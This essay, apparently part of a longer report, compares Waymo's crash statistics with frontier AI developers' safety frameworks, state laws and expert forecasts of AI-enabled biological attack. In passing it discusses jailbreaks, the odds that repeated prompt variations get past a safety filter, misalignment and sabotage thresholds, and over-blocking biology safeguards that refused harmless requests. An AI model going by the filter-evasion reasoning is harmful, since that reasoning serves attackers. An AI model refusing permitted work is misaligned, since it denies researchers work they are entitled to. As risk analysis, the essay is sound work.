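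Calculating a crash rate for sober drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, which nobody records by neighbourhood. But a rough estimate is possible. If drunk drivers were involved in 30 percent of the crashes in Waymo's most serious category, as they are in American road deaths, removing those crashes would lower the expected number from 58 to about 41. Waymo had three, which is still 93 percent fewer.

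Waymo models an attentive driver as a person who is unimpaired and watching the hazard. In simulation, researchers can put this driver in the same situation as the software and see which avoids the crash. They can't calculate a crash rate per mile for such a driver, because real people are attentive only some of the time.

Insurance claims also allow a comparison with drivers of newer cars. In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90 percent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. These figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had roughly a fifth fewer claims than average, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains only a little of its advantage. The study counted liability claims, which people bring against a driver they hold responsible, so it also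 partly accounts for fault, which critics say Waymo's main figures ignore.

Professional drivers might be the fairest comparison for a taxi service, but the data are poor. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared automated vehicles in San Francisco with human Uber drivers when Waymo had reported only about a million driverless pilot miles there. A report that circulated in New York in July 2026 concluded that Waymos were more dangerous than the city's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026) writes in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that a third of the report's statistical case was a crash in which a Tesla driver going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light. One of those cars, in which a passenger died, then bumped an empty Waymo.

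### Why deaths are harder to settle than injuries

RAND, a research organisation, put the American rates for 2015 at 78 injuries and 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 70 injuries for every death. Chance typically changes a count of *k* events by about √*k*, which is 1/√*k* of the total. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, average drivers in its cities would have had about 1,000 injury crashes, and chance would typically change that number by 3 percent. At the national death rate, they would have had about three deaths, and chance could easily make that one or six.

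Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, asked how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. By the formula used earlier for the American average, a fleet with a death rate of *p* per mile has a chance of e^(−*pn*) of driving *n* miles without a death. Setting this chance at 5 percent gives the highest *p* that remains plausible:

e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

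By the rule of three, if a fleet drives *n* miles without an event, the 95 percent upper bound on its event rate is about 3/*n*. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher than *p*, a fleet must therefore drive about 3/*p* miles without an event. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the RAND researchers used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo now covers about 50 million miles a quarter.

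Waymo has therefore almost reached RAND's number, but that number applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by September 2025, though the company was not directly responsible for either. One was the crash at the red light. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed him.

With two fatal crashes instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3. If there were no further fatal crashes by June 2026, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 6.3 divided by 271.3 million miles, or 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. With a third, it would be 2.9. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* gives an estimate of about 1.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles for a human-driven vehicle. Waymo's mileage therefore doesn't yet support a statistical claim that its cars are in fewer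 fatal crashes than human-driven ones, and the company says the same.

Proving a modest improvement would take much longer. A fleet with 20 percent fewer deaths has a rate of 0.87 per 100 million miles instead of 1.09. For the difference to stand out from chance at 95 percent confidence, the deaths it avoids over *n* miles must exceed 1.645 times the random variation in its own count:

(1.09 − 0.87) × 10⁻⁸ × *n* > 1.645 × √(0.87 × 10⁻⁸ × *n*)

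Solving for *n* gives about 5 billion miles, which is also RAND's figure. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) points out that calculations like this one, which use the normal distribution, are inaccurate when there are few crashes. For example, the formula gives only 78 million miles for a fleet with 80 percent fewer deaths, which is less than the 275 million needed by a fleet with no deaths.

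A city deciding whether to admit Waymo could reasonably expect fewer deaths on ordinary streets, though this prediction is based on injuries and simulations. Waymo's advantage over human drivers grows with the severity of the crash. In a company study that reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, Waymo's software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The prediction would be weaker for freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles and a mistake is more likely to kill.

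### The dispute over whether the evidence is sufficient

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports the doubts of several independent researchers. Matthew Raifman, of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that miles per death are the most accurate measure of safety available. Zipper calculated that Waymo's two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, its total at the time, came to one per 64 million miles, which looks worse than the American average of one death per 80 million.

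The Argument replied that these two figures measure different things. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, there has been one death in 200,000 miles of driving, but each car has been in one fatal crash in 100,000 miles. Zipper used the first measure for humans and the second for Waymo. On the second measure, humans have a fatal crash every 56 million miles, slightly worse than Waymo's 64 million. Philip Koopman's method divides each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths in 127 million miles, or one per 270 million. The Argument is right about the error, but two crashes are too few to rank Waymo against human drivers. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will need about 2 billion miles.

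Zipper goes too far, however, when he concludes that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than a trip with a human driver. The injury and airbag data are enough to tell for Waymo on city streets. He is right about Tesla and Zoox, because neither publishes the necessary mileage and Waymo's results are not evidence about their software.

Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and lacked the raw data. Waymo publishes a downloadable list of its crashes and a downloadable map of its mileage. The IIHS study, published six months after Zipper's article, provided much of the independent analysis Liu wanted, although it had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures. Liu's complaint that Waymo drives mostly on slower streets is weaker, because the human benchmark also excludes freeways.

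Koopman pointed out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so he would expect its occupants to suffer only a third as much harm as those of ordinary taxis, even if Waymo drove no better. But empty seats can't explain why crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself were 95 percent below the benchmark rate, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

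Critics also object that Waymo relies on remote staff to help its cars in confusing situations and reveals little about how often they do so. The crash record still measures the service as it operates, with that help included, but it is limited evidence about the safety of a much larger fleet with fewer helpers per car.

Software updates are a harder problem. Koopman suggests that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because the new version might be much more dangerous. This would make proof almost impossible for deaths, as no version would be in use for long enough, but it is feasible for injuries. In 50 million miles, human drivers in Waymo's cities would have nearly 190 injury crashes, so a serious deterioration would show up within a quarter, though a bad update could hurt people before anyone noticed. Later figures from Waymo (2026), covering 220 million miles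 to the end of March, show the same 82 percent reduction in injury crashes as the June figures, so the most recent miles were probably about as safe as the earlier ones.

Zipper's last objection is that automated vehicles could increase total driving enough to offset their lower crash rate. If they crash 20 percent less per mile but people travel 30 percent more, crashes rise by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Waymo answers that its reduction is over 80 percent, so total driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent to cancel the benefit. This is the wrong calculation, because the benefit depends on how much human driving each Waymo mile replaces. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers have 3.77, so its service reduces injury crashes if at least 18 percent of its miles replace human driving. If half its miles are driven without passengers, about 36 percent of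 the miles with passengers must replace human driving. Most robotaxi passengers would probably otherwise have gone by car, but the share could be too low in a city where most would have taken trains or buses.

### Most of the proof came after the launch

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its published evidence that year came mainly from 6.1 million miles with trained operators behind the wheel. According to the company's own paper, that mileage was enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, which happen much more often than severe ones.

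The early driverless record was also inconclusive. *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, reported no injuries in the first million miles without a driver. By the rule of three, that is consistent with a rate of up to 3 injury crashes per million miles, which is above the current human benchmark for Phoenix. A 2024 study of 7.1 million miles was the first of these to show a large reduction in injury crashes, of 80 percent. The result for serious injuries required the 56.7 million miles that Waymo had driven by January 2025, more than four years after the launch, and there is still no such result for deaths.

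Kalra and Paddock had already concluded in 2016 that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that accurate measurement might have to wait until a great many automated vehicles were on the road. Waymo was allowed to launch without first proving that its cars were safer than human drivers. It had tests, simulations and an argument that the remaining risk was acceptable. It then expanded city by city while the crash data accumulated, and nobody asked the other people on those roads whether they consented to being part of the experiment.

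American companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, but they still don't have to report their mileage. IIHS considers this system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of self-driving cars. If Waymo stopped publishing its mileage, outsiders could no longer calculate its crash rate.

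## What frontier developers and US state laws set in place of a risk limit

Frontier developers have no equivalent of Waymo's crash rate to publish, but they do publish safety frameworks. These are company policies that list the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and the precautions it will take if a model has them. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely on capability thresholds, and none sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on frontier models do not set one either.

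### Thresholds, safeguards and the people who decide

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to create a new weapon with effects comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Other thresholds cover AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, such as training their successors, and models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

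For CB-1, Anthropic promises classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and protection against theft of the model's weights. For more capable models, it separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone.

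This division dates from February 2026. Under the original policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. That commitment was the closest thing in the policy to a limit, because it named a condition under which the company had to stop. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. By contrast, no road agency lets a robotaxi company drive less safely because its rivals do. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses the research-automation threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or that all its close competitors have strong safety measures. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy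 v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with a model. If their case depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve it. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

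OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how it meets Californian and European law. The newer document sorts abilities into three tiers. In biology, a model reaches the second tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year keeps the baseline from rising with each release. A model reaches the third tier if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological agent from start to finish without human help.

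OpenAI may treat a threshold as reached when it can't rule out that a model has reached it. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but gives no figure for them.

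Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. The company calls its thresholds critical capability levels and tests models for early signs that they are approaching one. If a model reaches a level, an internal governance body reviews the argument that the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

A European manufacturer of driverless vehicles also chooses its own acceptance criteria, but a public authority reviews them and can refuse approval. A frontier developer writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and releases the model itself.

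### From test results to release: Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 together with Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with safeguards for general use. In the system card, the report that accompanies a release, Anthropic compared the model's biological abilities with benchmarks it had set for each test.

| Test | Threshold it bears on | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
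| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | CB-1 | 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | 75th percentile of human participants | Above it |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Score of a specialised protein model | Above it |

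Anthropic concluded from the first three tests and its wider evidence that the model might cross CB-1, and treated the model as if it had. Anthropic plans to retire the DNA test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory.

The model also beat the benchmarks in both CB-2 tests, yet Anthropic decided that it did not cross that threshold. It regards these tests as early indicators of abilities that a weapons designer would need but that would not be enough on their own. Anthropic therefore based its decision on exercises with people. Biologists who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero. Nobody gave it a 4, the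 score for help that only a world-leading expert could provide.

Another exercise gave more cause for concern. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Only two of the five biologists were experts in plant disease. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best non-expert team beat one expert team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the non-experts had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario.

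Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses. The model rarely produced a new idea, reassured users about obstacles until they challenged it, made order-of-magnitude errors and sometimes misreported the findings of papers. A team without an expert might not notice such mistakes. These weaknesses are a reasonable ground for the decision, because a model meets CB-2 only if it can replace the expert throughout the whole process, including production and release. But Anthropic had not stated in advance how serious the weaknesses had to be, or what result would have outweighed them. MCNAIR also found, in an outside review of the public evidence, that the decision rested mostly on the exercises with people.

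Anthropic had already called its finding that the previous model, Mythos 5, fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It restricted the model's use for biology research more widely than the rules for CB-1 required, and kept those restrictions for Mythos 5.1. It judged that with these safeguards, the catastrophic risk from known weapons was low but not negligible, and released the model.

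How strict to make the safeguards is a separate decision. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the general-use version of Mythos 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut these blocks by about 85 percent in August because they stopped too many harmless requests, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change made the model more useful to researchers and may have slightly increased the risk. Without a stated risk tolerance, outsiders can't tell how much extra risk Anthropic would have accepted for that benefit.

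Safeguards also have to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that the company disclosed in its August risk report. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations with its models. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, which limits the danger. But Anthropic's policy required this safeguard, and tests of the models' abilities could not have revealed that it was missing.

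In November, Anthropic again decided that a new model, Mythos 5.2, did not cross CB-2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

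### An outside assessment of twelve frameworks

The most detailed comparison of company frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the highest score any of the twelve received on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

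SaferAI defines a risk tolerance as the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on setting one. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so nobody could tell whether a model had exceeded the tolerance.

These scores measure companies' written frameworks, and a company could act more or less cautiously than its framework requires. The criteria also come from a risk management model that SaferAI's researchers helped develop, so a low score partly means that a company manages risk differently from that model. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. These limitations don't weaken the finding on risk tolerance, which anyone can check by looking for a probability in the frameworks.

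Later versions come a little closer to stating a limit. OpenAI now says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it doesn't publish a maximum for either. Anthropic (2026) says its new risk reports quantify risk across its deployed models, but the main conclusions of its August *Risk Report* (2026) are in words. The report's headings describe the expected harm from known misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend) as "low" and severe hidden misalignment throughout a model as "very unlikely". Expected harm is the right concept, but Anthropic doesn't give a number for it.

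Ratings such as "low" make changes in risk hard to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The risk might have doubled or grown a hundredfold, and readers can't tell how far "low" is from a level at which Anthropic would withdraw a model.

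### How state laws define a catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

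New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses nearly the same definition after amendments in 2026. The version that legislators passed in 2025 set the threshold for deaths or serious injuries at 100 and prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The amendments removed that prohibition, which resembled the European test for driverless vehicles but had no human driver as a benchmark for what counts as unreasonable. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar but also requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

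None of the three laws sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The phrase "foreseeable and material" excludes far-fetched dangers, but it could describe a chance of one in 20 or one in 10,000. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with their thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, and the state can fine a developer that violates its own framework. Vague commitments are therefore harder to violate, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

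| Rule or framework | Severity | Limit on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| EU rule for driverless vehicles | One death | No more than human driving; 10⁻⁷ per hour as an optional figure |
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | None |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses | "Acceptable levels" |
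| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | None; aims to keep risk "reliably low" |

The severities differ enormously. Fifty deaths is about half a day's toll on American roads, whereas COVID-19, Anthropic's comparison for new biological weapons, killed millions. Anthropic deals with the statutory definitions in a separate compliance document. Adding a single probability to the Californian definition would make a poor limit because it would allow the same chance of an attack that kills 60 people as of one that kills 10 million. At a 1 percent yearly chance, the expected toll is 0.6 deaths a year for the smaller attack and 100,000 for the larger. A useful limit would have to become stricter as the possible death toll rises.

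### The argument over capability thresholds

Developers can test a model's abilities before release, but they can't observe the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose 100 groups would consider a biological attack, each has a one-in-1,000 chance of attempting one in a given year, and each attempt has a one-in-100 chance of succeeding with a model's help. The chance of a successful attack that year is then about

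100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000

If each of the three inputs could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere between one in 27,000 and one in 37. Tests of the model mainly help estimate the last input, while the number of groups and their intentions are matters for intelligence agencies. A developer that published a figure of one in 1,000 in its framework could therefore give a false impression of precision.

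Anthropic's first policy set a much simpler number than a risk limit: a sixfold safety margin in scale between the models it tested and those that might be dangerous. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because its methods could not give confident predictions of that kind, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. It has also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models, and now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

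Stelling and colleagues reply that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can't easily examine it. A written tolerance would also make it obvious when a company relaxed its standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly objects that OpenAI's 2025 policy generally doesn't specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work. Without that requirement, two companies could adopt the same threshold and type of classifier, and one could release its model with ten times the risk of the other.

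Ziosi and colleagues object that a model's ability is only a proxy for risk. An international guide to writing product-safety standards supports their objection, because it defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Developers can answer that the guide suits products with a record of failures. Thresholds also have a real advantage over waiting for a casualty rate, since they at least require developers to act before anyone is hurt.

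But thresholds are becoming harder to test. In February 2026, Anthropic said that confidently ruling out that the model had reached its research-automation threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The model also passed most of the automated biological tests, so the decision there came to depend on expert opinion about its weaknesses. Developers prefer thresholds to probabilities because thresholds depend less on judgement, but this advantage shrinks as models become more capable.

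A rough estimate is enough for the critics' case. A range from one in 27,000 to one in 37 is too wide to show that a model meets a limit of one in 1,000, but a regulator could learn from it that the developer can't rule out a risk far above the limit, and which inputs the developer needs to investigate. Developers could keep capability thresholds as the trigger for safeguards and publish such ranges alongside them. OpenAI says it already estimates the probabilities, so it could start by publishing those estimates.

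## A forecasting study of AI-enabled biological attack and the search for a reference rate

Frontier developers don't publish a maximum probability of catastrophe, but outside researchers have tried to estimate the probability itself. Some of their most detailed work concerns biological attacks. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It also asked how the answer would change if AI models reached certain abilities, or if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers. (An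 LLM is a large language model.)

| Condition | Risk of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. They would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage point increase, or almost 90 percent. A developer can provide only part of this protection, because it can't make DNA companies screen their customers. A robotaxi's safety also depends on what other people do, but Waymo's crash record already reflects how other drivers behave.

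The 0.3 percent is the nearest counterpart to the human driver's 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. It covers a specific harm over a specific period, so a regulator could in principle ask whether AI pushes the risk above it. But NHTSA's rate is based on counted deaths, while the experts were judging an event that might never happen. Their estimate was also unconditional, so it includes whatever help they expected attackers to get from AI by 2028, and the rate without AI should be lower. For example, if they saw a 10 percent chance that AI would match the virologists in time, and a 1.5 percent risk in that case, the risk otherwise would be about 0.17 percent (0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.17 ≈ 0.3).

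Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a second baseline by modeling how an attack would unfold. It covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus. Righetti put the yearly chance that they cause an epidemic at 0.15 percent (90 percent range 0.02 to 1.4 percent), rising to 1.0 percent (0.15 to 13 percent) if AI could coach many more people through both the laboratory work and the planning. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

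In Righetti's model, the increase takes expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so 14,000 is a little over 1 percent of the road toll. Someone who wants a much stricter limit on this risk than on driving therefore has to rely on catastrophe aversion, the top of Righetti's range (305,000 deaths a year), or the other ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

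### What a laboratory trial changed

Both estimates depend on whether AI can help a beginner do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Their 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

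Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. The AI group got further on most steps, and a pooled analysis estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. They also warned against treating the result as a worst case. The participants were beginners at both biology and using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

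The result surprised forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. The median forecast was a success rate of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 40 and 30 percent, and superforecasters were the most accurate, predicting 16 and 8 percent. Subject-matter experts also supplied the 0.3 percent baseline, so their poor forecasts on a question with a known answer are a reason to trust that baseline less, although most of the error came from overestimating the danger.

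When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without it. That fivefold advantage would raise their median to 0.7 percent, about double the original figure, so they evidently regard laboratory skill as one obstacle among several.

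The first round of this survey also casts doubt on the 1.5 percent. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025, which most participants in the original study had not expected until after 2030. Taken literally, their conditional forecast then put the risk in 2028 at 1.5 percent. Yet Parry and colleagues, who began their work that August, still got a median of 0.3 percent. Perhaps some forecasters hadn't heard about o3, or perhaps the test seemed less important once a model had passed it. The 1.5 percent is what experts in 2025 said they would believe if a model matched the virologists, not an estimate of the current risk.

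More recent evidence suggests greater danger. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Some participants therefore failed because of bad advice, not just a lack of manual skill. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. These findings suggest that Parry and colleagues' forecasters could have been too low when they expected a 2026 repeat of the laboratory trial to show 7 percent success with AI.

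Repeating the trial for every release would be difficult. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million. That is small for a frontier developer, but the trial took a team of four a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR suggests two such trials a year, with quicker tests for the models released in between. The proposal covers only releases that a company can reverse, which excludes models with published weights.

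### Why nobody can calculate a crash rate

Waymo's crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. A similar rate for AI catastrophes would have a numerator of zero, since none has occurred, and no agreed denominator. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) lists the lack of historical data and developers' limited understanding of their models' inner workings among the sources of uncertainty.

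Possible units of exposure include models, users, conversations and years, and any of them can be misleading. Suppose people have 100 billion conversations with AI models a year and AI contributes to one catastrophe a century, or one per 10 trillion conversations. If students doubled the number of conversations by asking for more help with homework, the rate per conversation would halve, but the risk of a catastrophe each year would stay the same. Unlike most robotaxi miles, which carry some risk of a crash, nearly all chatbot conversations carry no risk of an epidemic.

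Even if researchers agreed on a unit, they could not add up many years of experience, because each model differs from the last. Koopman suggests restarting the count of robotaxi miles after each major update. Frontier developers who did the same with their models would have to restart every few months, with no injuries to count in between.

Attackers also adapt, whereas pedestrians don't search Waymo's software for flaws that would cause a crash. Suppose a filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests in testing. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 independent variations has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and can share it with others. The 99 percent rate also may not hold for attackers' requests, because it was measured only on requests that the testers thought of.

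A few quiet years say very little. Suppose we consider it equally likely that the true yearly risk is 0.3 percent or 1.5 percent. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 0.997⁴ = 98.8 percent at the lower rate and 0.985⁴ = 94.1 percent at the higher one. After four such years, the probability that the higher rate is correct has fallen from 50 percent to

94.1 ÷ (98.8 + 94.1) = 48.8 percent

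It would take about 240 years without a catastrophe to bring that down to 5 percent. By the rule of three, showing that the annual risk is below 0.3 percent would take 1,000 such years. These calculations also assume that the risk stays constant, which is highly implausible for frontier AI.

### Past disasters without AI

One possible reference rate is how often similar disasters occurred before AI could contribute to them. Nobody is known to have deliberately caused an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. But the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected cover accidental releases as well as attacks, and the record of accidents is disputed. Many virologists attribute the 1977 influenza epidemic, which killed an estimated 700,000 people, to a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. The origin of COVID-19 remains contested.

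Humans have caused zero, one or two such epidemics in the 80 years since the Second World War, depending on which of these count. That is a rate of 0, 1.25 or 2.5 percent a year. Even one would put the historical rate at about four times the experts' 0.3 percent. If only deliberate attacks count, there have been none in 80 years, which is consistent with any annual rate up to about 3.7 percent. We therefore can't tell from history whether 0.3 percent is too high or too low.

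Cyberattacks have a better historical record, at least for smaller harms. Without help from a language model, the NotPetya malware did roughly $10 billion of damage in 2017, far more than the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. A regulator could estimate how often attacks of that size happened before 2022 and watch for an increase. Loss of control has no earlier record because it can't happen without AI.

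### Expert forecasts and their spread

Experts can forecast events that have never happened, but their forecasts vary widely. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. By comparison, the road death rate in the most dangerous American state is only 3.4 times the rate in the safest, and that gap reflects a real difference between places. The forecasters were all estimating the same event in the same year. Their answers were considerably closer in the second survey, after they had seen the trial results and each other's answers. They may have learned from this information, but people can also converge on a wrong answer.

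Estimates from different panels are also hard to reconcile. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts older forecasts of an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity into yearly risks. Up to 2030, the risk is 0.04 percent a year according to the superforecasters and 0.18 percent according to the domain experts. One percent of humanity is about 80 million people, 800 times the threshold of the 2025 study. If the experts' 0.18 percent and the 2025 study's 0.3 percent were both correct, 60 percent of human-caused epidemics that killed 100,000 people would go on to kill 80 million, a share that few people would defend.

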